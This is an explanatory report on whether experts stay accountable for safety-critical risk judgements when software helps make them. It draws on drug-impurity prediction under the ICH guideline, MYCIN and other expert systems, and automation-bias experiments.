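# Human accountability when decision-support tools assist safety-critical risk judgements

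## What does it take to be accountable for a judgement a tool helped to make?

A safety-critical risk judgement is a decision about how likely and how severe a harm is, where an error can injure or kill people. Toxicologists make such judgements about impurities in drugs, engineers about spacecraft, police officers about people who have received threats, and AI developers about their own models. Increasingly, these experts use decision-support tools, which are software that gives a score, category, list or recommendation to the person who formally makes the decision. That person is the accountable expert, a named individual who must explain and justify the judgement and who faces consequences for it. Safety engineers, lawyers, psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether the expert is still accountable in practice when the tool does much of the analysis, or whether the tool's output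 gradually replaces the expert's judgement and the expert only signs off on it.

### An impurity, two programs and a signature

Making a drug leaves traces of other chemicals in it, and a few of these can damage DNA and so cause cancer. Drug companies sort impurities by this risk under *Assessment and Control of DNA Reactive (Mutagenic) Impurities in Pharmaceuticals* (2023), a guideline that regulators and industry agreed on through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). If nobody has tested an impurity, the company should use two programs, one rule-based and one statistical, to predict its Ames test result from its chemical structure alone. The Ames test is a standard laboratory check for whether a substance causes mutations in bacteria.

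This invented case is modelled on a compound from *The importance of expert review to clarify ambiguous situations for (Q)SAR predictions* by Foster, Fowkes and colleagues (2020). (Q)SAR means predicting a chemical's activity from its structure. A toxicologist at a drug company gets the structure of an impurity from the process chemists and enters it into both programs. The rule-based program returns an alert because the molecule contains an aromatic amide, which can turn into an amine and then into something that attacks DNA. The statistical program returns "negative" with 40% confidence, a level at which its predictions are right about 70% of the time.

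In the note attached to the alert, the toxicologist finds an exception for related compounds with a group that draws electrons away from the ring. Her impurity has a bromine atom that might do the same, though it narrowly misses the exception as written. She then looks up two close relatives in the statistical program's data and finds that both tested negative in several strains of bacteria. She decides that the alert does not hold here, writes a page of reasons, puts the impurity in Class 5, which means the company may treat it as non-mutagenic, and signs. If she had accepted the alert, the company would have had to test the substance or keep it below a limit. The default limit for long-term treatment is 1.5 micrograms a day, which corresponds to a theoretical extra cancer risk below 1 in 100,000 over a lifetime.

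Five years later the company applies to sell the drug and reruns its predictions. A newer version of the statistical program now returns "positive", and an assessor at the regulator asks why the impurity is in Class 5. The toxicologist has to either defend the reasons she wrote down or abandon them. A reversal like this is uncommon. Hasselgren, Bercu and colleagues (2020), in *Management of pharmaceutical ICH M7 (Q)SAR predictions*, followed 3,367 compounds through successive versions of six models. Vendors release new versions about once a year, and a drug typically takes six or seven years to reach registration. In every model, fewer than 5% of predictions changed from negative to positive over the whole period.

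### What the expert can inspect

The first program in the story is a rule-based tool, which applies rules written by experts or drawn from them. An expert system is the classic example. The second program is a data-driven tool, which produces its output from patterns fitted to past cases. Data-driven tools range from simple statistical scores to large language models.

The difference matters because an expert can read a rule and dispute it. The alert in the invented case came with a mechanism and a list of exceptions, so the toxicologist could ask whether each step applied to her molecule. A fitted score gives her much less to examine. She can mostly test it only by counting how often it was right across many cases, which gives her an average, although she is signing for one particular impurity.

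For another compound that Foster and colleagues reviewed, the rule-based program flagged a chemical group called an N-methylol, which can release formaldehyde. The statistical program returned "negative" with 58% confidence, a level associated with about 75% accuracy. When the reviewers checked the training examples behind that prediction, they found none containing an N-methylol, which the confidence figure could not have shown them. The program had assessed other parts of the molecule. The reviewers rejected the negative result, and the laboratory test came back positive.

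The contrast is not absolute. Experts sometimes write rules from proprietary data, so a user may be able to read a rule without seeing the evidence behind it. This statistical program displays its nearest training compounds, which is the only reason the reviewers could catch the problem, but many tools don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, revised 2023) describes American judges who used risk scores in sentencing and parole without fully understanding how the software calculated them, partly because the algorithm was a trade secret. A civil society group later tested one such tool by comparing the scores of 7,000 defendants with what those people went on to do, which no judge could do while hearing a case.

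### Four senses of responsibility

"She is responsible for the classification" can mean at least four things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) takes its list of meanings from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

| Sense | What it means | In the impurity case |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Having tasks and duties that go with a position | Reviewing the predictions is the toxicologist's job |
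| Causal | Having contributed to the outcome | Her review moved the impurity into Class 5 |
| Moral | Being the author of the outcome, and open to blame if one fell short of a standard of care | She knew of the alert and could have asked for a laboratory test |
| Legal | Being liable to punishment or to pay compensation | If patients come to harm, a court may have to decide whether she or her employer is liable |

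A person or tool can have one of these kinds of responsibility without having the others. In Porter and colleagues' account, causing an outcome is necessary for moral responsibility and for liability but is never enough by itself. A tool can cause an outcome and have tasks, but it cannot have the other kinds of responsibility because it cannot choose to do otherwise. Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as a yes-or-no matter. A person is causally responsible if they are a necessary element in some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. For assisted judgements, it is often more useful to ask how much the person's own contribution determined the result, and researchers have proposed a formula for calculating this. Some people also answer for things they did not cause. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) gives the example of a captain, who is responsible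 for everything that happens on the ship.

Accountability is different again because it needs a second party. Bovens (2007), writing about European officials in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, an auditor, a superior or a professional body. Consequences need not follow in any given case, but they have to be possible, since otherwise the actor is only supplying information. Transparency alone is also not enough, because it doesn't require anyone in particular to look. The toxicologist is therefore accountable because the assessor can question her and refuse the application; a complete log of every prediction and click would not be enough.

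Under Bovens's definition, an expert can be fully accountable for a judgement in which they had very little part. An expert who copied the tool's output onto the form owes the same explanation to the same assessor as one who spent a week on the judgement.

### Knowledge and causal influence

Whether that is fair depends on whether the person is morally responsible. Philosophers usually set two conditions for this. The person must have had some causal influence on the outcome, and must have known, or been in a position to know, what the decision could lead to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds free choice as a third. A tool can weaken either of the first two without any visible change to the form or the signature.

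The first requirement is knowledge. If the statistical program had shown only the word "negative", and there had been no second program, the toxicologist would have known that such predictions are usually right but nothing about why this one should be. Ignorance does not always excuse an expert, and *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) offers a usable test. Contrary evidence counts as accessible if somebody with the expertise the role demands could recognise it by making a proper effort, but not if the workload or the tool's design puts it out of practical reach. An expert who skips a check within her reach is negligent. The paper distinguishes this from the stranger failure of seeing the contrary evidence and following the tool anyway. Both are forms of automation bias, the tendency to use a tool's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence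 oneself, which experimenters have measured in pilots and doctors.

Something close to that second failure happened in 1988, when the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The crews of two nearby warships had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but their captains did not dispute the cruiser's identification because they assumed its Aegis defence system gave its crew information they lacked.

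Tools can also add to knowledge. The toxicologist found her two reassuring related compounds in the statistical program, and without it she might have had only the alert.

A person's causal influence on a judgement can shrink even when no one is careless. Under the ICH guideline, the absence of alerts from both programs is "sufficient to conclude" that an impurity is of no mutagenic concern, and experts review the result only "if warranted". A toxicologist who signs off an impurity on that basis has done what the guideline expects, and any other toxicologist would have produced the same result.

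Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how such a narrowing affects people. They had 274 online participants oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen always showed six possible responses, but the software let participants select six, four, two or one of them, depending on their group. In the last emergency, every response led to a crash. Participants with a single option felt less responsible for the crash than the others, felt they had known less, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the outcome. They had also decided faster and more accurately. Participants with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. Everyone could reject all the options, but participants did so in under 2% of decisions.

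The participants were lay people playing a game, and people can feel less responsible without being so. Still, the losses they reported match the philosophers' two conditions rather closely. Awkwardly, accuracy improved only in the group that had no real choice left.

### The responsibility gap

If the toxicologist could not have known and hardly influenced the result, there may be no one else to blame either. The developers of the statistical program did not choose its output for this molecule and may have had no way to foresee it. The company followed the guideline. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap, arguing that the less people can control or intervene in what complex computer systems do, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it.

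Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether such a gap exists and whether it has much to do with computers. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) defines a gap as a case in which no participant is counterfactually responsible, meaning roughly that none of them could have prevented the outcome by choosing differently. Groups of people can produce such a gap without a machine. Porter and colleagues deny that responsibility can disappear. They argue that it must lie with the people and institutions that designed, approved, bought and used the system, even if there are so many of them that it is hard to identify who is responsible. Others want to close the gap by design. The theory of meaningful human control, which *Human-controllable AI* (2025) summarises, sets two requirements: the system must respond to the moral reasons of the people it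 serves ("tracking"), and its behaviour must lead back to a human who understands and accepts their part in it ("tracing").

A few philosophers think a gap in responsibility might be welcome, since it would spare individuals unfair blame and relieve them of hard decisions. Ryan, Porter and colleagues, in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, reject this view on safety grounds, because an organisation that cannot say who was responsible for what has trouble learning from accidents. They propose basing moral responsibility on answerability. A person is answerable if it is appropriate to ask them for a justification, and whether they are blamed depends on the reasons they give.

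That only partly solves the problem for assisted judgements, where there is nearly always someone to ask. The harder case is an expert who is present and willing to answer, but can give no reason except that the tool returned "negative".

### Three views of what tools do to accountability

People who build and use the impurity programs tend to think that the tools make expert judgement more disciplined and leave a record of it. Hasselgren and colleagues note that anyone who overrules a prediction has to explain why and provide supporting information, and that citing experience alone is not enough. Expert review can improve on the predictions. On 17 compounds chosen because they were hard to predict, a cautious combination of the two programs gave 5 right answers, 6 false alarms and 3 missed mutagens. After Foster and colleagues reviewed the predictions, there were 11 right answers, 3 false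 alarms and 2 missed mutagens. They acknowledge that 17 is a small number, and they work for the company that sells both programs. It is also not entirely clear what a review has to contain. Amberg, Barber and colleagues observe in *Establishing best practise in the application of expert review of mutagenicity* that the definition of expert analysis remains largely open, and they mention attempts to automate the expert's part with machine-learnt rules.

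Critics say that the person loses control of the judgement but is still held responsible for it. Safety researchers use the terms "liability sinks" and "moral crumple zones" for cases where the nearest human takes the blame for a wider failure. Institutional pressure can put even an expert who distrusts the tool in this position. Jovchevski and colleagues describe doctors who risk being flagged as overprescribers, and eventually losing their licences, if they depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, a prescribing system, so their freedom to disagree is only formal. But the blame does not always fall on the human. The same paper cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom thought risk-assessment tools not particularly reliable but still preferred to use them because this lowered their own professional risk, at the defendant's expense.

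The remaining view is that human discretion should shrink where tools are more accurate. Even Jovchevski and colleagues accept that if a system reliably outperforms people by a wide margin at a task they cannot check in reasonable time, deferring to it can be rational and human intervention may do harm. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require human oversight where the human adds nothing to safety. Accountability would then have to move to whoever chose the tool, tested it and decided which cases it may settle alone.

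Whether a tool should settle a judgement depends largely on its accuracy, which somebody has to establish for each kind of case. The drone experiment was set up so that the software was right until the last round. On the 17 hard compounds, each impurity program was right less than half the time. On ordinary datasets, the two programs agree on 70–85% of compounds, and where they agree, their accuracy is as high as 90%. That is a decent argument for letting the programs settle routine impurities, but it gives little reason to take the decision away from the toxicologist whose two programs disagreed.

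## What did expert systems leave to the expert?

Doctors faced a version of the toxicologist's problem in the 1970s, when researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, which became the best-known expert system. It recommended antibiotics for patients with serious infections. *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* reproduces the instructions on its opening screen, which describe the program as "designed to advise you" on the choice of treatment. The doctor would still write the prescription, but it is less obvious how much of the reasoning the doctor would still do. That depends on how the program arrived at its advice.

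### Rules, questions and explanations

An expert system keeps its knowledge separate from the program that uses it. The knowledge base holds the rules, mostly if-then statements that specialists supply. The inference engine applies those rules to a case, and the explanation facility displays the rules behind a question or conclusion. This separation lets a specialist add or correct a rule without reprogramming the rest. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes the work of turning an expert's knowledge into a knowledge base, which it calls knowledge engineering.

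The following short chain of rules is much simpler than MYCIN's own. It uses a clue to tuberculous meningitis that *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes as easy to miss.

1. If the patient had headaches and other neurological symptoms for a week before admission, there is evidence that the meningitis is tuberculous.
2. If there is evidence that the meningitis is tuberculous, the treatment should cover tuberculosis.
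3. If the treatment should cover tuberculosis, recommend antituberculous drugs that are safe for this patient.

MYCIN's inference engine worked backwards from its goal, a method called backward chaining. To recommend a drug, it needed rule 3, which depended on whether the treatment should cover tuberculosis. That was determined by rule 2, which in turn depended on rule 1 to establish whether there was evidence of the disease. No rule could determine how long the patient had had headaches, so the program asked the doctor. The doctor could type WHY to see the rule behind the question, or HOW after a conclusion to see the rules that had led to it.

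Most medical rules are not certain, so MYCIN's specialists used their experience to estimate a number for each one, called a certainty factor, for how strongly the conditions supported the conclusion. If one rule supported tuberculosis at 0.6 and another at 0.5, the program combined them as 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8.

A doctor using MYCIN could follow the program's reasoning step by step, but the program controlled the conversation. MYCIN's builders concede in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* that a doctor who had noticed something crucial could not volunteer it and had to wait for the right question. *Major Lessons from This Work* adds that MYCIN's rules did not distinguish between different kinds of statement. Some were definitions, some were causal (streptomycin can cause deafness), and some could be chance patterns from a single hospital. A doctor would often have had to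 know the medicine already to tell which kind a rule was.

### MYCIN against the specialists

Yu and colleagues tested MYCIN's advice on ten cases of infectious meningitis. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked difficult cases from a county hospital's records. Five Stanford specialists, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed treatment from the same written summaries that supplied MYCIN's input. Each case had ten prescriptions, including MYCIN's recommendation and the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated every prescription without knowing who had written which, or that one came from a computer.

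The evaluators found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five Stanford specialists, 62.5% for the best specialist, and 30% for the student. MYCIN, three of the specialists, and the treating doctors covered the treatable organism in all ten cases. The treating doctors did so partly by prescribing more drugs. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one or none would have been enough.

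The evaluation covered only ten cases, and MYCIN led the best specialist by two ratings out of 80. The evaluators also disagreed. For a patient with meningococcal meningitis, four chose penicillin, as MYCIN did, while the other four wanted a second drug as well and rated penicillin alone unacceptable.

The study's larger limitation, for accountability, is that it compared MYCIN with doctors rather than having doctors use it. It is good evidence that the advice was sound, but it can't show whether a doctor with that advice would have prescribed better or caught the program's mistakes. Other people had also already examined the patients, and the written summaries determined what information the program received.

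### The Leeds program and the paper form

In Leeds, the surgeon F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues built a program for diagnosing sudden abdominal pain. It used Bayes' theorem to compare each patient with the records of earlier ones, and contained no rules from experts. For each of seven conditions, the program multiplied how common the condition was by how often people with that condition had each of the patient's symptoms. It rated the condition with the largest product as the most probable.

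In 1971 the group ran the program on 304 patients at the city's General Infirmary. They entered the findings of the registrar, a mid-ranking hospital doctor, and did not show the output to the clinical team. The program's leading diagnosis was right in 91.8% of cases, against 79.6% for the most senior doctor who saw each patient. Of its 25 failures, eight involved patients with an illness outside the seven conditions it covered, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst. In two more, the doctors could not agree on what findings to enter. The program therefore still depended on somebody to examine the abdomen and to notice when a patient fitted none of its categories.

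Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, then tested the program as an aid, with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients in eight hospitals. They compared a baseline period with a later one in which doctors had the computer. The first doctor to see the patient made the right diagnosis in 45.6% of cases in the baseline period and 65.3% in the later one. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92% of patients, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

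The computer accounted for only part of this improvement. In four of the hospitals, Adams and colleagues gave some doctors only a structured form for recording the patient's symptoms and signs. Those doctors' accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7%. With both the form and a computer, accuracy reached 64.8%. More than half of the gain therefore came with the form, which made doctors collect the evidence systematically but left the judgement entirely to them. Where doctors also received feedback on their past diagnoses, every hospital averaged 68% or more. An earlier experiment in Leeds suggests that such gains have to be maintained. The accuracy of doctors working without the program's advice rose from 73% to 84% while they were getting feedback from the computer, and slipped back when the feedback stopped.

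Adams and colleagues worried that doctors might "fall under the spell" of the computer, but thought that this had not happened. They based this on their impression that the few hostile doctors had ignored the system and the others had used it responsibly, not on a count of how often anyone followed wrong advice.

The program was also less accurate at other hospitals. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested it on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals and found it right in 48–59% of them. An amended version was right in 56–62%, and the doctors in 65%. Sutton concluded that programs based on Bayes' formula had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain. Whether formulas in general predict better than clinicians is an older and wider dispute, but these results at least show that a program's accuracy at one hospital may be a poor guide to its accuracy at another.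 Part of the difference may be due to who examined the patients. Adams and colleagues point out that the original study used registrars, while theirs relied on more junior doctors.

### Why MYCIN stayed in the laboratory

MYCIN never entered routine patient care, and the reasons its builders give in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* are mostly mundane. Stanford's doctors were satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, a doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to questions, many of which asked for laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When the machine was busy, a consultation could have taken 30 minutes to an hour.

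Keeping the rules current also depended on experts. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) had listed as a strength of MYCIN that infectious disease experts could easily update and correct its knowledge. But two of the project's infectious disease specialists were leaving Stanford, money for extending the knowledge base was hard to find, and the computer scientists wanted to move on to new problems. Work on the program stopped in late 1978. Within five years a new generation of antibiotics had changed the treatment of many common infections, and MYCIN's rules did not include them.

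The builders put these lessons into ONCOCIN, a program for planning chemotherapy that doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic began using in 1981. It took over a task doctors already had to do, filling in a chart of the patient's progress, and using it took five to seven minutes. Doctors could enter findings in any order and skip most of them. When the program displayed a treatment plan, the doctor could accept or modify it, then check and sign the printed notes. As in MYCIN, the doctor was still reacting to the program's proposal.

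### Oracles and critics

In 1990 Randolph Miller and Fred Masarie criticized what they called the "Greek oracle" model, in which the doctor gives the program the facts, waits, and receives an answer. They argued that designers should abandon it because doctors know far more about their patients than they can ever type into a program. They wanted the user to stay in charge and take whatever was useful from the program.

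In a critiquing system, the expert first makes a plan, and the program then comments where its rules point to a problem. In 1983 Curtis Langlotz and Edward Shortliffe adapted ONCOCIN to work this way, so that the doctor entered a treatment plan and the program responded to any differences from its own plan. The expert therefore has her own reasons before she sees any advice. Modern workflows that require an independent first judgement are designed to achieve the same thing.

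Stephanie Guerlain and colleagues tested critiquing in blood banks in 1999. Their program followed laboratory staff as they worked out which antibodies were in a patient's blood, which helps prevent dangerous transfusions, and commented when a step looked wrong. Staff who received the critiques made fewer misidentifications than those who did not. In a case for which the program's knowledge was inadequate, the critiqued group did no worse than the others. This is encouraging because an oracle tends to do the most damage in such cases, where a user who has done no analysis has no basis for questioning a wrong answer.

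If a critiquing program stays silent about a bad plan, the expert may take the silence as approval, which is an omission error. The risk is greatest in cases the program's rules do not cover, and neither an oracle nor a critic reliably warns the user of such cases. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) observed in *Expert Systems* that systems like MYCIN often did not record the limits of their knowledge.

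### Advice for people who are not specialists

MYCIN's users were doctors, but when expert systems moved into industrial safety, some builders had less qualified users in mind. Engineers who assess the risk of a chemical or nuclear plant need to estimate how likely its operators are to make a serious mistake. The techniques for doing this are called human reliability analysis, and in the 1980s too few people knew how to choose among them and apply them.

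Abdouni's doctoral thesis *HERAX* (Aston University, 1989) presented an expert system of the same name for designers and managers. HERAX guided the user in selecting a suitable technique and carrying it out. It covered three existing techniques and included a list of factors that affect human performance and a data bank of error probabilities. It could also provide explanations, so Abdouni suggested using it for training. He expected it to save time and resources.

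HERAX chooses the method for its user, which creates a difficulty that MYCIN did not have. A specialist can read a rule and object that it does not fit the case, but a plant manager who needs a program to choose the method probably can't tell when it has chosen badly, however clear the explanation. The manager's name may still go on the risk assessment, even though the relevant judgement then belongs mostly to whoever wrote the rules.

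### How far to trust the experts

An expert system's authority comes from the people who supplied its rules, and in the 1990s safety engineers were arguing about how far to trust such people. Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, reviewed the psychology of judgement for engineers who had to approve safety-critical software. Regulators and customers could require that such software fail less than once in a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. No test can run that long, so approval depended on an expert's assessment of the design, the test results and the developer's working methods.

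Strigini accepted that experts, having seen many designs, can often spot a flaw by recognising a familiar pattern. But he doubted that they could reliably turn a mass of mixed evidence into a probability, especially for rare events. To become good at such estimates, people need to see many similar problems, have relevant evidence about them, and learn the right answers afterwards. No expert can meet those conditions for near-perfect software, because nobody has seen enough of it fail. He thought it more reasonable to believe an expert who says that a system will not be reliable enough, since that expert may well have seen such systems fail.

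Researchers disagreed about this, and Strigini acknowledged drawing mainly on the pessimists. He proposed two checks on an expert's judgement. Either the expert has usually been right before, or she can explain how she used the evidence clearly enough for somebody else to check the inference. The toxicologist can pass both checks more easily than the software assessor, because there are many impurities to assess and a laboratory test can show fairly soon whether she was right.

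### Combining two programs

The ICH guideline on drug impurities builds on these systems by using both a rule-based program with the same basic design as MYCIN and a statistical program that, like the Leeds program, learns from past cases.

*Principles and procedures for handling out-of-domain and indeterminate results* (Amberg, Andaya and colleagues, 2018) sets out the five classes to which an assessment can assign an impurity. Classes 1 and 2 are for impurities that tests have shown to be mutagens, with Class 1 for those known to cause cancer. An impurity with an alert and no test data goes into Class 3, and the company must control it as a mutagen or test it. Class 4 is for an impurity that shares its alert with a compound that has tested negative, either the drug itself or a related compound. Class 5 is for an impurity that has no alert, or whose alert can be dismissed on sufficient evidence.

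Two programs can disagree, and either may be unable to give an answer. A result is equivocal or indeterminate when the evidence points both ways. It is out of domain when the molecule is too unlike those the developers used to build the program. These programs therefore give some warning of their limits, unlike the systems that Bobrow and colleagues described. Hasselgren and colleagues combined the outputs cautiously. Any positive makes the overall result positive. If neither result is positive and at least one is equivocal, the overall result is equivocal. Two negatives make a negative, and a negative with an out-of-domain result counts as out of domain.

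Amberg and colleagues checked what these combinations are worth on 15,886 chemicals from drug companies' private collections, all with Ames test results. Most had played no part in building the programs. Overall, 17.25% were mutagens. The most informative combinations were these:

| Rule-based program | Statistical program | Chemicals | Share that were mutagens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 1,253 | 59.7% |
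| Positive | Negative | 499 | 37.5% |
| Negative | Positive | 353 | 24.7% |
| Negative | Negative | 7,978 | 8.1% |
| Negative | Out of domain | 2,027 | 11.8% |
| Out of domain | Out of domain | 1,558 | 11.8% |

A competent reviewer has most to offer when the programs disagree. Most of the chemicals in these cases were harmless in the test, so a company that always accepted the positive prediction would do a lot of needless testing and control. If it always dismissed that prediction, it would let through a mutagen in at least a quarter of these cases.

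### Overruling a prediction

An expert may overrule a positive, negative or inconclusive result from either program, and the cases that Foster and colleagues reviewed show possible reasons for doing so. In one, the impurity was an acid built on benzofuran, a pair of fused rings, one of which contains oxygen. The statistical program returned "positive" with only 7% confidence. The rule-based program returned "negative", but warned that the molecule shared a feature with known mutagens that its rules did not explain. Under the cautious rule, the overall result was positive.

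The reviewers checked the evidence behind each output. The rule-based program's warning was based on mutagens that were all furocoumarins, which damage DNA by a mechanism that involves light and needs a larger ring system than this impurity has. The statistical prediction was based on mutagens with amine or nitro groups, which are well known to cause mutations and which the impurity lacks. The most similar compound in the data had tested negative in five strains of bacteria. The reviewers put the impurity in Class 5, and the Ames test was negative.

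Expert knowledge can also be a reason for caution. For another compound, the rule-based program returned "negative" but flagged a group of atoms it had no data on, and the statistical program returned "out of domain" because of the same group. The reviewers found no test results for similar compounds. But they knew that chemists use this compound to attach fluorine to other molecules, so it is reactive, and a reactive molecule may also react with DNA. They chose Class 3, which no rule or past case in either program would have led to, and the test was positive.

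The reviewers assigned no class to three carboxylic acid halides. Some of these chemicals react with DMSO, a common laboratory solvent, to form a mutagen, so the Ames result can depend on the solvent. Foster and colleagues accept that experts may interpret such compounds differently, and suggest showing instead that the manufacturing process removes them.

A regulator expects specific reasons for dismissing an alert. *Protecting Public Health Using Quantitative Structure-Activity Relationships and Expert Knowledge*, a 2024 poster by staff of the US Food and Drug Administration, explains how to do so by comparison with a similar compound that tested negative. The applicant has to show that the test was sound, normally with five bacterial strains, and that the alert has the same chemical surroundings in both molecules. Any other alert needs its own argument. In one example, a company could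 not use its drug's negative result to dismiss an alert in an impurity, because a bulky group next to the drug's amine may have kept the drug from turning into a mutagen, and the impurity had no such group.

Of the 109 assessments that FDA staff examined, 14 used this kind of argument. Common faults were comparison compounds that were not similar enough and weak or missing test data. Some applicants used a comparison drug that had itself tested positive. People made these arguments with the programs' output in front of them, so requiring written reasons does not guarantee good ones, though it does let an assessor find the bad ones.

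### When the software changes

A recorded reason can also go out of date. In Hasselgren and colleagues' study of software updates, the combined result of a rule-based and a statistical program changed from negative to positive for an average of 2% of compounds between 2014 and 2018, and from positive to negative for 3.8%. None of the compounds had Ames results, so the study measured how stable the predictions were, not whether the newer ones were more accurate.

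Some of the changes reflected real discoveries. After researchers published evidence that boronic acids can be mutagenic, the developers of one rule-based program added an alert for them, and compounds it had previously predicted to be negative became positive. An expert who had signed off a boronic acid before then might have had no way to know of the risk, but she would have a weaker excuse if she never checked again. ICH later advised that companies need not rerun predictions throughout a drug's development, but should do so before applying to sell it.

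### Is the expert's review still needed?

The case for expert review usually begins with an industry survey. In *Use of in silico systems and expert knowledge for structure-based assessment*, Sutter, Amberg and colleagues (2013) asked drug companies for their programs' negative predictivity, the share of negative predictions that are correct. Rule-based programs alone reached at least 78% in every company. With an expert's review or a second model added, the figure was often above 90%.

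That is weak support, because the improvement could have come from the second model rather than the expert. Negative predictivity also depends on the proportion of mutagens among the chemicals tested. In the collection that Amberg and colleagues studied, a program that called every chemical negative would have been right about 83% of the time. When two predictions were both negative, they were right about 92% of the time, with no expert involved.

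Between May 2016 and April 2017, FDA scientists assessed 519 impurities with the help of prediction programs. Amberg and colleagues report that when the programs' combined result was negative, the scientists changed it to positive in 2.1% of cases, and when it was positive, they changed it to negative in 4.2%. Of the indeterminate results, they changed 61% to negative and 11% to positive, and left 28% as they were. The scientists therefore rarely overruled a clear prediction but resolved most of the indeterminate ones. The figures don't show how many of their changes were right.

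Reviews take time, and a difficult one may need several specialists, a literature search and even lawyers if the company wants to use confidential data. Amberg and colleagues therefore want the effort to match the risk. When both programs give a clear negative, they think a quick check that neither has missed an obvious alert may be enough. They would extend this to some out-of-domain results. Where the rule-based program was negative and the statistical one was out of domain but gave a probability below 0.2, 8.8% of chemicals were mutagens, close to the 8.1% for two negatives.

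Novel molecules are the strongest reason to keep a fuller review. Among drugs approved in 2016 and 2017, 18% of the impurities had an out-of-domain result, and companies resolved 70% of those with expert knowledge. Treating every out-of-domain impurity as a mutagen would be safe for patients but would require more testing and slow approvals. The reactive fluorine compound would have got through if they had all been treated as harmless.

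A toxicologist who glances at two negatives and signs will probably miss most of the mutagens that both programs missed. In the private collections, both programs missed roughly 650 mutagens among 7,978 chemicals, or 8.1%. FDA reviewers changed only 2.1% of negatives to positives, so even if every change was right, they caught mutagens at about a quarter of that rate. The comparison is uncertain because the two samples are different and some of the 650 may reflect errors in the Ames test, which does not always give the same result twice.

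## How do tools change what experts decide?

The toxicologist who glances at two negative predictions and signs is not necessarily careless. She may have seen hundreds of such pairs, nearly all for harmless impurities, and each one gives her less reason to open the data behind the next. Psychologists call this kind of drift automation bias and have studied it since the 1990s, at first mainly in aviation. It leads to commission errors, in which the expert acts on a tool's wrong advice, such as a false alarm, and omission errors, in which she misses a problem because the tool did not flag it. Both happen only when the tool is wrong, so the damage depends on how often it is wrong and how much it helps her the rest of the time.

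### From the screen to the decision

Tools first affect what experts pay attention to. A tool's output is usually the clearest thing on the screen and takes almost no effort to read, so the expert looks there first. Because the output answers her question, she stops searching for other evidence sooner than she would alone. If she does come across contrary evidence, she may give it less weight than the tool's answer, or look at it without taking it in. When the tool fails to flag a real problem, nothing prompts her to look elsewhere. She may also act on wrong advice before seeing the evidence against it, or despite having seen it.

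In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained automation bias mainly in terms of attention. They argued that it overlaps with complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little because it usually works. In both cases, people shift attention away from checking the system, especially when they have several tasks at once. Parasuraman and Manzey thought that experts were prone to this as well as beginners, and that simple practice would not cure it. Checking a reliable machine less is often sensible because it leaves more time for other work, but people get few reminders to check a machine that rarely fails.

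*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map, and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction six times. The researchers had warned these students that the aid could fail and told them that the gauges and map were always right.

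Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although checking the gauge or map would have exposed the mistake. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

The students thought the aid was fallible. On average they guessed that about 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%. The more strongly students agreed that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and map, the more wrong instructions they had followed (a correlation of 0.66). They answered the questionnaire after the flights, so relying on the aid may have led to this feeling, rather than the reverse.

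Skitka then tested whether people ignore contrary evidence or never look at it. Seventy students imagined being a pilot whose computer recommended shutting down one engine while the gauges pointed to the other. They made this choice 18 times, each time knowing how reliable both sources were. Overall they had no preference for the computer, and they mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. A similar scenario about a car's warning system also found no overall preference. Skitka concluded that commission errors come from failing to check. Her results fit that conclusion, but her scenarios showed everyone the contrary evidence and its exact reliability. Experts at work rarely know such figures, so they can more easily explain away a reading they don't like.

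In another of her experiments, 144 students did the flight task alone or in pairs. Neither a second person watching the gauges nor the word "Verify" next to every instruction made a difference to either kind of error. Students who had the two kinds of error explained to them beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, against 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events as the others. The explanation may have helped only with wrong instructions because those give people something to check.

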